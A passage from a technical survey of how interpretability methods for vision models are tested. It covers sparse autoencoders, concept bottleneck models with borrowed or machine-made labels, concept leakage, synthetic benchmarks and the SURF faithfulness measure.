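An SAE with random weights has learned nothing, so it should score poorly on a measure of interpretability. Kumar and Ahuja tested their own measure with random concepts for the same reason. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using CLIP's embeddings (the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for each image).

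TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both controls on both datasets, and the matching scores dropped clearly. Three older measures did worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, introduced the first, the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. It barely distinguished the trained SAEs from the controls, but it is a score for single latents, and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over the whole SAE. The second measure, which trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, failed on CUB but not on COCO. The third measures how well an SAE preserves which images lie close together, and the untrained SAE scored better on it than the trained ones.

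Studies outside vision have found similar problems. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and obtained interpretability scores close to those for trained models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two standard scores for language-model SAEs can get worse as training goes on.

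A completely untrained SAE is an easy control to beat, however. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed only part of the SAE at random, either the directions of the latents or their activation patterns. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that edits the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Klotz and colleagues did not test TAPAScore against this harder control.

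### Larger dictionaries match better but may respond worse

A larger dictionary has more latents, so some will match an attribute by chance. Even the untrained SAE's matching score rises steadily as the dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 latents. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score from the trained one at each size.

They tested four kinds of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of active latents per image (here 32), and BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of images. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. With CLIP embeddings, coalitions matched attributes better than single latents for every kind of SAE. On CUB, all four scored well below a linear classifier trained for each attribute on the same embeddings, so CLIP encodes much more about these attributes than the SAEs isolate.

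On COCO, matching improved with dictionary size before levelling off, and on CUB it did so for some SAEs. The response to edits often followed a different course:

| SAE | CLIP, synCUB | CLIP, synCOCO | DINOv2, synCUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at large sizes | Peaks at 256–512, then falls less sharply |
| BatchTopK | Follows matching, which peaks at 512 | Falls at large sizes | Roughly stable |
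| JumpReLU | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 | Peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately |
| Matryoshka | Follows matching, which peaks at 256 | Rises until 2,048 | Best at the largest sizes |

The conflict is clearest for TopK on CUB, where the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, although the TAPAScore had started to fall at much smaller sizes. Across all the SAEs, higher matching scores correlated with better responses on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for coalitions and negative for single latents, so choosing an SAE by its matching score would not have helped there.

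A plausible reason is that a large dictionary has room for latents as specific as "tennis scene", which fit the labels well but don't depend on the ball. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. This advice holds less well for DINOv2, an image model trained without text, because the declines there were mild and Matryoshka SAEs did best when large.

It may also depend on how little data the SAEs were trained on. Klotz and colleagues trained them on CUB and COCO, and CUB is small. On CUB, larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries also reconstructed new images less accurately, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting. An SAE trained on millions of images might tolerate a larger dictionary.

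### Collages and other recent tests

Fel and colleagues had earlier tested SAEs on images with known contents. Their Soft Identifiability Benchmark has twelve sets of collages, each combining four objects from a collection of 9 to 20, such as gems or playing cards. They generated the objects with Midjourney and made 4,000 collages per set, half for training and half for testing. The SAE gets exactly as many latents as there are objects. The accuracy for object $j$ is

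$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i} \; \Pr\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $y_j$ records whether the object is present, and $\lambda$ is a threshold. The formula picks the latent and threshold that best predict the object.

Ordinary SAEs scored 80% to 83% on average across four vision models. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE, which restricts its directions to weighted averages of real activations, scored 94% to 96%. If 20 objects appear equally often, each is missing from 80% of the collages, so a latent that never switches on is 80% accurate. With nine objects, such a latent is 56% accurate. The archetypal SAE is well above this baseline, but the ordinary ones may not be far above it.

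With the collages, we know exactly what each image contains, without relying on human labels or an image editor that might make mistakes. But the collages are visually simple, as Klotz and colleagues point out, and the test expects one latent per object, so it doesn't allow for an object being split across several latents. It also has no before-and-after pairs. The most interesting comparison between the two tests is still missing, because Klotz and colleagues did not include the archetypal SAE among the four kinds they tried.

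Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated the activations themselves from known directions. A TopK SAE recovered about 3,000 directions almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but with about 12,000 directions the similarity was only 0.18. They used a million examples in each setting to make it unlikely that a shortage of data caused the drop. The result only partly supports the worry about large dictionaries, because the number of true concepts grew with the dictionary, whereas on CUB and COCO the concepts stayed the same.

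Tests without known concepts have given confusing results. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), one model captioned patches of images, and a language model used the captions to generate a hypothesis about what activates a latent. The language model then used this hypothesis to predict the latent's activation on other patches. The interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. One TopK SAE explained 95% of the variance in the embeddings but scored 0.02. Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, the score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures, including MonoSemanticity.

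Their score also has weaknesses. Captions lose visual detail, so a low score may be due to the captions, and they checked the score against human judgement on only two latents. Still, the results support Klotz and colleagues' decision to rely on labelled concepts, because measures that disagree this much cannot all be good proxies for human understanding.

### What a responsive latent leaves open

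A high TAPAScore is evidence of concept correctness only for the matched latents, which may be a small part of the SAE. synCUB has 43 attributes, each matched to at most three latents, so it can test at most 129 latents in an SAE that may have as many as 4,096. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents capture backgrounds or low-level features that matter to the model but have no label in CUB.

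The score also gives limited evidence of object grounding. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matched latents showed birds with orange underparts. Latents that respond to orange anywhere on the bird would also activate when an edit turned a brown back orange, and would receive full credit.

The test does not measure model faithfulness, because it involves no classifier. A latent can respond correctly to every edit and still be irrelevant to a classifier's decision, like the CAV that tracked belly colour while the network relied on the beak. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) therefore measure separately whether a latent is interpretable and whether it can steer the model.

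Klotz and colleagues suggest, as future work, changing the matched latents directly and checking whether a classifier's predictions change accordingly. Running the classifier on both images of a pair would show whether its output depends on the edited attribute, but not whether that dependence passes through the matched latents.

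## Concept models trained without human labels, checked against known concepts

The scores of a post-hoc CBM have names from the start, unlike an SAE's latents. The names may not fit, however, because the images that the model has to classify rarely have human concept labels. Researchers therefore take the labels from another dataset or have a VLM produce them. Schmalwasser and colleagues checked both approaches on images whose concepts are known.

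### Borrowed labels and machine-made labels

PCBM, the original post-hoc CBM by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, builds its concept layer from CAVs. The example images for "striped" can come from Broden, a dataset of photographs labelled for objects, parts, textures and colours. The CAV for stripes may therefore be trained on images of curtains and then applied to images of birds.

The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues avoids this change of subject by having CLIP label the task images themselves. With CLIP's encoders $e_V$ for images and $e_T$ for text, the label of image $x$ for the phrase $t_k$ is

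$$\tilde{c}_k(x) = \cos\big(e_V(x),\, e_T(t_k)\big).$$

VLG-CBM (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces these graded scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. An image gets the label 1 for "yellow belly" if the detector draws a box for that phrase with confidence above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Schmalwasser and colleagues define a faithful concept layer as one with the smallest possible concept error on the task images of birds, not just on the images of curtains. This definition amounts to concept correctness. The standard is relative because even the best possible layer will make mistakes if the backbone's activations contain little information about a concept.

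### Random scores that classify well

Researchers usually judge a post-hoc CBM by its class accuracy. This would be a fair test if only meaningful concepts could produce accurate classifications. But Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can also succeed with random scores, by working out the original activations from them. Their proof makes three assumptions:

1. The activations lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, so $a = Uz$, where $z$ has only $m$ entries and the columns of $U$ are the directions of the subspace.
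2. The network's own head is linear up to the softmax, the step that turns class scores into probabilities, so $g(a) = \text{softmax}(W_g a)$.
3. The concept layer is $\pi(a) = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a fixed matrix of random numbers with $K \ge m$ rows and $\sigma$ is an invertible function such as tanh.

The following classifier then reproduces the original network's predictions exactly:

$$h(c) = \text{softmax}\big(W_g\, U (PU)^{\dagger} \sigma^{-1}(c)\big).$$

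Reading from the right, it undoes $\sigma$, recovers $z$ with the pseudoinverse $(PU)^{\dagger}$, rebuilds the activations and applies the original head.

For example, suppose a network has two activations, with $a = (2, 1)$ for a goldfinch, and computes its goldfinch score as $a_1 + a_2 = 3$. We draw three random combinations of the activations and give them concept names:

| Name | Random score | Value for this bird |
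|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | $a_1 + 2a_2$ | 4 |
| Black crown | $-a_1 + a_2$ | −1 |
| Long tail | $2a_1 - a_2$ | 3 |

The first two scores add up to $3a_2$, so $a_2 = 1$. Subtracting the second score from $a_2$ gives $a_1 = 2$. A classifier that gives the three scores weights of 2/3, −1/3 and 0 therefore computes 8/3 + 1/3 = 3, the original goldfinch score, and it matches the original classifier on every other image too. The explanation would attribute 2.67 points to "yellow belly" and 0.33 to "black crown", although the names are unrelated to the scores. The third score is redundant because two independent scores are enough to recover two activations.

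Real activations have hundreds of dimensions and are unlikely to lie in a perfectly flat subspace. If they lie close to a curved surface with $m$ dimensions, the number of random scores needed to preserve the distances between them grows linearly with $m$ but only logarithmically with the full number of dimensions. A flexible enough classifier could then learn to undo the projection approximately, though the exact proof doesn't cover this case.

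Schmalwasser and colleagues filled concept layers with random numbers, froze them and trained only a sparse linear classifier on top. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random scores and approached that of the same backbone without a bottleneck. The activations also became easier to reconstruct from the scores. PCBM, label-free CBMs and VLG-CBM performed about as well as random layers of the same size. Results on CIFAR-10, CUB and Elements were similar, with the trained layers only marginally ahead. Random layers need many scores to do well, so high accuracy from a very short concept list would be harder to dismiss.

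Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a related weakness that they call the linearity problem. If the concept layer multiplies the activations $f(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$ and the classifier multiplies the result by $W_f$, the output is $W_f W_c f(x)$. The product $W_f W_c$ is a single matrix, so the model is equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Early CBMs had non-linear concept layers, but most recent models built on VLMs have linear ones. A short concept list still limits the model somewhat, because with $K$ concept scores it can use at most $K$ independent directions in the activations.

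Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear layer between the concept scores and the classifier, which they say makes accuracy reflect how relevant the concepts are. Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof suggests that this does not always hold, because a flexible classifier can undo an invertible non-linearity. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* also recommends comparing a model trained with relevant concepts to one trained with irrelevant ones. If both are equally accurate, the accuracy does not come from what the concepts mean.

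*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in models that learn their own representations. A standard CBM learns to predict each concept $c_j$ from one part of its representation, $z_j$. This encourages $z_j$ to contain the concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information that the classifier can use. The paper proposes the Minimal CBM, which also learns to predict $z_j$ from $c_j$ alone. This works well only if $z_j$ contains little else.

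### Concepts learned from other pictures

When a concept layer learns from an auxiliary dataset, the main risk is covariate shift. "Striped" means the same in both datasets, but the images look different, so a direction that detects stripes on curtains may miss them on birds. Schmalwasser and colleagues limit the damage with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \Omega + \lambda.$$

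The concept error on the task images is at most the sum of the error on the auxiliary images, half the measured distance between the two sets of images, an allowance $\Omega$ for the limited sample, and $\lambda$, the combined error of the concept layer that does best on both sets together. They treat $\lambda$ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both sets. This is a further assumption, since the two sets may share a definition of "striped" that no linear layer can express.

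To estimate the distance, they train a classifier to tell auxiliary images from task images by their activations. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance is about $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. Guessing has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, while an error rate of 0.1 gives a distance of 1.6. Half of 1.6 is 0.8, and the error on a yes-or-no concept cannot exceed 1, so the bound then hardly limits the error. The distance is more useful for ranking candidate datasets. It estimates one risk to concept correctness without requiring concept labels for the task images.

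Schmalwasser and colleagues tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) on Elements, a dataset of synthetic shapes with known colours and textures. The backbone had learned from images with several shapes, but the PCBM had to sort images of a single shape into 36 classes. They trained the PCBM's concept layer on four kinds of image and passed its scores to two classifiers. One learned from the scores in the usual way, and the other applied the fixed rule that defines the classes in terms of true concepts.

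| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shapes, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several shapes, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several shapes, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different patterns with the concept | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

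The trained classifier was perfect in every case, so its accuracy did not show how the concept layers differed. With the concepts learned from different-looking patterns, the fixed rule gave the right class for only 21% of the images.

Concept accuracy can also mislead. It was higher for the layer trained on patterns (77%) than for the layer trained on several shapes that all had the concept (70%), but the second layer's concept vectors were much closer to the true concept directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 against 0.47. The 36 classes combine three colours, four shapes and three textures, so each image has three of the ten concepts, and a layer that predicts that every concept is absent is 70% accurate. The layer trained on shapes probably did something close to this, but it must still have ranked the concepts well, because the fixed rule was 99% accurate with its scores.

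Across all pairings of the four kinds of image, the estimated distance correlated above 0.9 with the change in concept error from one kind to the other. Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared CUB with Broden, after matching names such as "bill" and "beak", and found a correlation above 0.85. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two datasets. When the datasets differed, the positive examples came from one and the negative examples from the other. A concept detector could therefore do well in training by recognising the dataset, so this design may have caused some of the error.

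*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) found that explanations of the same model change with the probe set, the example pictures used to produce them. Some of this variation is unavoidable because an explanation can name only the concepts that the probe set covers. Covariate shift between probe sets also contributes, because the same concept name can correspond to different directions in the model's activations.

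### Labels that are wrong in a consistent way

Machine-made labels avoid covariate shift because they describe the task images, but some of them are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues find that the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Let $\delta_k(x) = \tilde{c}_k(x) - c^*_k(x)$ be the difference between the machine-made and the true label for concept $k$. For the usual linear concept layers, training on the machine-made labels is as good as training on the true ones if

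$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_k(x)\, f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

for every concept $k$ and every activation $f_j$. This holds if the labels are all correct, or if the mistakes are unrelated to the activations and cancel out. It fails if a VLM assigns the label "boat" to every picture with water. Activations that respond to water then predict the mistake, and the "boat" score learns to respond to water. CLIP's mistakes on SUB are probably of this kind, since it often chose the species' usual attribute over the one in the picture.

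The two measures are the average size of $\delta_k$ and how strongly $\delta_k$ correlates with each activation. A concept is at risk only if both are large. On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared labels from three VLMs with a control in which they flipped 25% of the true labels at random.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with those labels | Concept accuracy, true labels | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
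|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (label-free CBM) | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The random mistakes did almost no harm, but the VLMs' mistakes did a great deal, and the trained classifier again hid this harm. With Grounding DINO, the fixed rule was barely better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. The detector labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but detected most other concepts poorly, probably because it was trained on natural photographs, not flat shapes on a white background. The result therefore shows that such failures can go unnoticed, but not that they are as severe on photographs.

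The correlation measure is less convincing for choosing between VLMs. Its average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO on this criterion. But the fixed rule ranks DINOv3 first, CLIP second and Grounding DINO last. The differences in correlation are also much smaller than the differences in accuracy.

The random control does not quite satisfy the theoretical condition either. Flipping a label can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, so the error is related to the concept and so to any activation that encodes it. Schmalwasser and colleagues found almost no significant correlations for the random flips, but the formula implies that some relation should remain. This relation would mainly pull the concept scores towards the middle. Images with the concept would still score higher than the others, which is consistent with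 the 98% accuracy.

On CUB, the errors of all three VLMs, measured against human labels for 50 concepts, correlated significantly with the activations, unlike errors from random flips. CUB's human labels are unreliable, so some apparent VLM errors may be annotation mistakes. CIFAR has no human concept labels and was used only for the test with random layers.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

Elements varies the source of the concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues built two synthetic benchmarks that vary more conditions and also measure whether a CBM is useful to the person using it.

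In one benchmark for decision support, where a model helps an expert decide, the task is to sort fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. In the main version, a robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 points for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows, and every robot also loses 16.5 points. The probability that it is a Glorp is the logistic function of 4.2 times this total. A robot whose only scoring features are a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and knees has a total of 0.5 and an 89% probability of being a Glorp. Without knees, its total is 3.5, which makes it almost certainly a Glorp.

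Researchers can vary the following conditions without changing this rule:

- **Modality:** The robots can appear as images, text descriptions or tables. The tables list the true concepts, which rules out detection errors.
- **Concept choice:** The list can include "pointy feet" as one concept, or give each of the ten foot shapes its own. A language model can also write the list.
- **Annotation quality:** The concept labels can be correct, noisy or produced by CLIP.
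- **Missing labels:** Labels can go missing at random, or more often when the concept is present than when it is absent.

The measure is gain, the CBM's accuracy after someone corrects its concepts minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. The ordinary network was 88% accurate. A CBM with a suitable list of seven concepts was 84.5% accurate before corrections and 92.0% after, a gain of about four points.

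Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the list with concepts that annotators might compile from the training images, which contained only six of the ten foot shapes. Each of the six became a separate concept. If a robot has one of the other four shapes, all six concepts are false, and corrections cannot indicate whether the feet are pointy. After corrections, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest, compared with 91% and 93% with the original list. The images, the rule and the type of model had not changed, so the failure comes from the data, specifically the missing concept.

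To isolate failures of the architecture, they compared different models that had all the necessary concepts and received perfect corrections. The test used a simpler rule under which 87.5% of the robots are Glorps. Corrections raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3%. ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions, stayed at 87.5% after one correction per robot and reached only 91.6% after all concepts were corrected. ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If its detector cannot recognise the concept, the two vectors are nearly identical, so the correction has almost no effect.

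Skirzyński and colleagues attribute all the remaining error in this test to the architecture. But some of it may come from the procedure, which corrects only robots whose predicted type seems likely to change, based on the model's own predictions. A model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence therefore receives few corrections.

The other benchmark covers automation, where a model decides the easy cases and leaves the rest to a person. The model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains all nine digits, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. When the model is unsure, a person can check individual concepts instead of the whole board. The work saved is the share of boards that the model decides minus the average share of concepts that the person checks.

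The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided. With clear images and no human help, a CBM decided 79.8% of the boards and an ordinary network decided 2.6%. The comparison favours the CBM because its concept detector already groups the digits by row, column and block, while the ordinary network has to learn these groups from 600 training boards.

When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the resolution, the CBM's concept accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, and the CBM decided only 58.8% of the boards. Since only the resolution changed, this loss comes from the data. The results also illustrate that a model can have high average concept accuracy and still make frequent mistakes when a decision depends on many concepts at once.

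### Corrections that reveal leakage

If a classifier uses a concept's score for what the concept's name means, correcting that score should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it. On the robot images, corrections lowered the accuracy of a label-free CBM trained on CLIP's labels from 71.9% to 53.6%.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept predictions to yes or no and replaced it with a standard high or low score. The model's yes-or-no answers stayed the same, but accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 when they entered the true answers. With a concept list written by a language model, accuracy fell by 7.8 points in both cases. A standard CBM with the suitable list lost no accuracy when they entered its own answers and gained 25.4 points when they entered the true ones.

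The label-free model's classifier therefore depended on the exact values of the scores as well as on the yes-or-no answers they represented, which is strong evidence of leakage. The standard scores come from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores, so unusual combinations of extreme values may also have contributed to the drop.

The same difference appears in photographs of skin lesions and birds. Derm7pt contains skin-lesion images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, and the CUB test covers 25 bird species and uses each photograph's original annotations.

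| Images | Concept labels used in training | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | Human | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| CUB, 25 species | Human | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, 25 species | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

On CUB, the label-free model is more than twice as good by class accuracy before corrections, but far worse after them. Although the CUB figures come from a single training run, random variation in training is unlikely to explain a 40-point drop.

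The pattern of mistakes matters for corrections, as it does for training labels. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions about the robots correctly. With the suitable concept list, the expert's answers gave 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's gave only 11%. The language model was no better than guessing on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

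Numerical measures of leakage are harder to interpret. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the class than the true concepts do. They found 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.108 for ProbCBM, and only 0.002 for ECBM, a model that learns concepts and classes together. ECBM's low score does not mean that it relies on its concepts. Before any corrections, it predicts the class directly from the image, so it has little need for extra information in its concept scores.

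Schmalwasser and colleagues found that PCBM leaked more information with a perfectly accurate concept layer (0.56 on a measure called NICC) than with the layer trained on different-looking patterns (0.41). A classifier can therefore use leaked information even if every concept is correct, and a lower leakage score does not mean that the concepts have the right names.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

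Saralajew and colleagues had traced much of the unexplained accuracy on CUB to backbones that draw on the whole image. Their wider comparison varied the size of the image patch available to each concept score:

| View of each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
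| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With smaller patches, the scores contain less information about the species, but concept accuracy also falls because a very small patch can miss a shape or a pattern. Reduced leakage therefore doesn't explain all of the drop in species accuracy, especially for the two smallest patches.

Training the model to recognise species is another source of leakage. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, training it on concepts and species together, instead of concepts alone, raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Post-hoc CBMs avoid this problem because they train the concept layer before the classifier, though they can still have the other problems described here.

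The length of the activation vector also carries information about the species. In a standard CBM, a longer vector raises many concept scores at once, and its length correlated with the number of concepts at their maximum (0.575). When Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of length, species accuracy fell sharply.

Leakage through the scores is different from information bypassing them, as happens in the concept embedding model. With labels for each photograph, this bypass mattered more than with class-level labels. The model identified 67.5% of the birds, but its visible scores accounted for only 52.2%. A linear classifier given the model's hidden concept vectors reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in those vectors. In a standard CBM, the visible scores accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, 57.2% out of 58.2%. Rounding them to yes or no reduced this to 52.1%, still well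 above the 37.5% that the human concept annotations support.

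## SURF: measuring faithfulness without any concept labels

On Elements, the fixed rule revealed errors that class accuracy did not show, but only because the concepts in each image were known. If an unsupervised method finds "direction 17" in a network, there is no label to compare it with. Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), needs no label because it compares the explanation with the model's own output. They published it in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

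Such a test uses a surrogate to turn an image's explanation into one score per class, then averages the distance between these scores and the model's over many images. Kumar and Ahuja reviewed earlier discovery methods and found that each came with its own measure, and that nobody had compared these measures with each other.

### Surrogates that ignore part of the explanation

ICE, a discovery method based on non-negative matrix factorisation, includes a surrogate that rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them to the network's own head. ConceptSHAP, which searches for directions that preserve the model's accuracy, trains a two-layer neural network to rebuild the activations. Neither surrogate uses the importances that the explanation assigns to its concepts.

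This can give a perfect mark to a bad explanation. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ for a yellow belly and $a_2$ for a twig, and its goldfinch score is $3a_1$. A photograph with $a = (2, 1)$ scores 6. An explanation finds both directions correctly but swaps their importances, giving 0 to the belly and 3 to the twig. ICE's surrogate rebuilds $(2, 1)$ from the concept scores 2 and 1 and runs the original head on it to get 6, so the error is zero. But anyone reading the explanation would think the network recognized a goldfinch because of the twig. Multiplying the listed scores by the listed importances gives $0 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 3$, half the network's score.

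ConceptSHAP's surrogate has the same weakness, and its trained part can also compensate for badly chosen directions, much as the trained classifier in a post-hoc CBM can work with random projections. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be as simple as possible because it represents the mental arithmetic a person would do to get from an explanation to the output. With 100 classes and one concept per class, SURF needs 200 arithmetic operations to compute the class scores from the concept scores, compared with about 614,000 for ICE's surrogate and about 205 million for ConceptSHAP's.

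### Deleting concepts

Other measures remove concepts in order of importance and count a steep fall in accuracy or the class score as a sign of faithfulness. ACE, an early discovery method, removes a concept by covering its pixels with grey. CRAFT, which splits concepts into sub-concepts by repeated matrix factorisation, sets a concept's score to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts.

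Kumar and Ahuja reject all such measures because they share two problems with pixel masking. It is unclear which value means that a concept is absent, and the altered activations may be unlike those of any real image.

For example, suppose one activation $y$ measures yellow and another, $b$, measures brightness, and $b$ is at least 0.5 in every photograph. The rest of the network outputs $4y$ if $b$ is at least 0.5 and $4y - 10$ otherwise. A photograph with $y = 1$ and $b = 0.8$ scores 4. Deleting yellow lowers the score to 0, a drop of 4, while deleting brightness lowers it to −6, a drop of 10. An explanation that ranks brightness first therefore does better on the deletion test, although brightness makes no difference to the score of any photograph.

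The example works because the network is nonlinear after that layer. SURF applies only to the last layer, where the argument is weaker because the head is linear. A linear head treats unusual activations the same way as ordinary ones, so subtracting a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that contribution. Deletion at the last layer is limited for a different reason, which is that a test that tracks only the drop in the predicted class's score shows whether the most important concepts are ranked first, but not whether all the contributions add up to the model's output.

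### The linear surrogate

SURF takes its form from the head itself. If $w_i$ is the head's weight vector for class $i$, $b_i$ a constant and $a$ the vector of activations, the model's class score is

$$y_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \left( \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert} \cdot a \right) + b_i.$$

The part in brackets measures how far the activations point in a certain direction, and $\lVert w_i \rVert$ is the weight of that direction. Each class therefore already has an explanation with one "concept", its own weight vector. SURF puts the discovered concepts in its place:

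$$\hat{y}_i = b_i + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(x).$$

Here $p_{i,k}(x)$ is the presence of concept $k$ in the image, computed as the discovery method prescribes, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance the method gives the concept for class $i$. If the network keeps separate activations for each image position, the surrogate also sums over positions. The surrogate has no parameters to train, so it cannot correct a mistake in the explanation.

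Kumar and Ahuja measure the error in two ways, both over all $C$ classes. For a single image, the mean absolute error (MAE) compares the raw class scores:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|.$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) compares the probabilities $q_i$ and $\hat{q}_i$ that the softmax produces from those scores:

$$\text{EMD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |q_i - \hat{q}_i|.$$

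An EMD of 0.2 means that the surrogate puts 20% of its probability on the wrong classes. The benchmark reports each measure averaged over the test images.

To see why the other classes matter, take a bird that the model classifies as a goldfinch but that also looks to it like a yellow warbler:

| Class | Presence × importance, summed | Surrogate's score | Model's score | Surrogate's probability | Model's probability |
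|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Yellow warbler | 0 × 2 + 0 × 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Crow | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The surrogate picks the same class as the model and gives it exactly the same score and probability. If the bird is in fact a goldfinch, both of ICE's measures, the relative error in the true class's score and the agreement on the top class, would be perfect. But the surrogate's runner-up is the crow, while the model's is the yellow warbler, so the explanation cannot show why the model chose goldfinch over warbler. SURF's measures reflect this error, with an MAE of $(0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2$ and an EMD of 0.25.

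Both measures are needed. If the goldfinch score were 10 for both the model and the surrogate, the other two classes would have almost no probability and the EMD would fall below 0.001, while the MAE would still be 2. Conversely, with 100 classes, an error of 3 in the goldfinch score alone adds only 0.03 to the MAE but may shift a lot of probability.

### Do random concepts score worse?

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations whose correct ranking is known. The perfect explanation uses the head's weight vectors. The second keeps those directions but has random importances, and the third has random directions and importances. The network is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about 100 kinds of object. Each cell below gives the share of images on which the surrogate and the model agree on the top class, followed by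 the EMD.

| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 0.000 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 100% / 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% / 0.000 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.5% / 0.862 |
| Random directions and importances | 3.3% / 0.882 | 97.6% / 0.125 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

SURF is the only measure that passes. ICE's surrogate detects random directions but not random importances, as in the example with the twig. ConceptSHAP's surrogate gives the perfect explanation a poor score and the fully random one a good score. When Kumar and Ahuja trained ConceptSHAP's surrogate to match the class scores directly, it agreed with the model on about 6% of the images, regardless of the explanation.

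The SURF column also shows that top-class agreement can be misleading. With random importances, the surrogate still picked the model's top class 97.5% of the time, but its EMD was almost as bad as with a fully random explanation. The MAE differs more clearly between the two settings, at 2.70 and 3.17.

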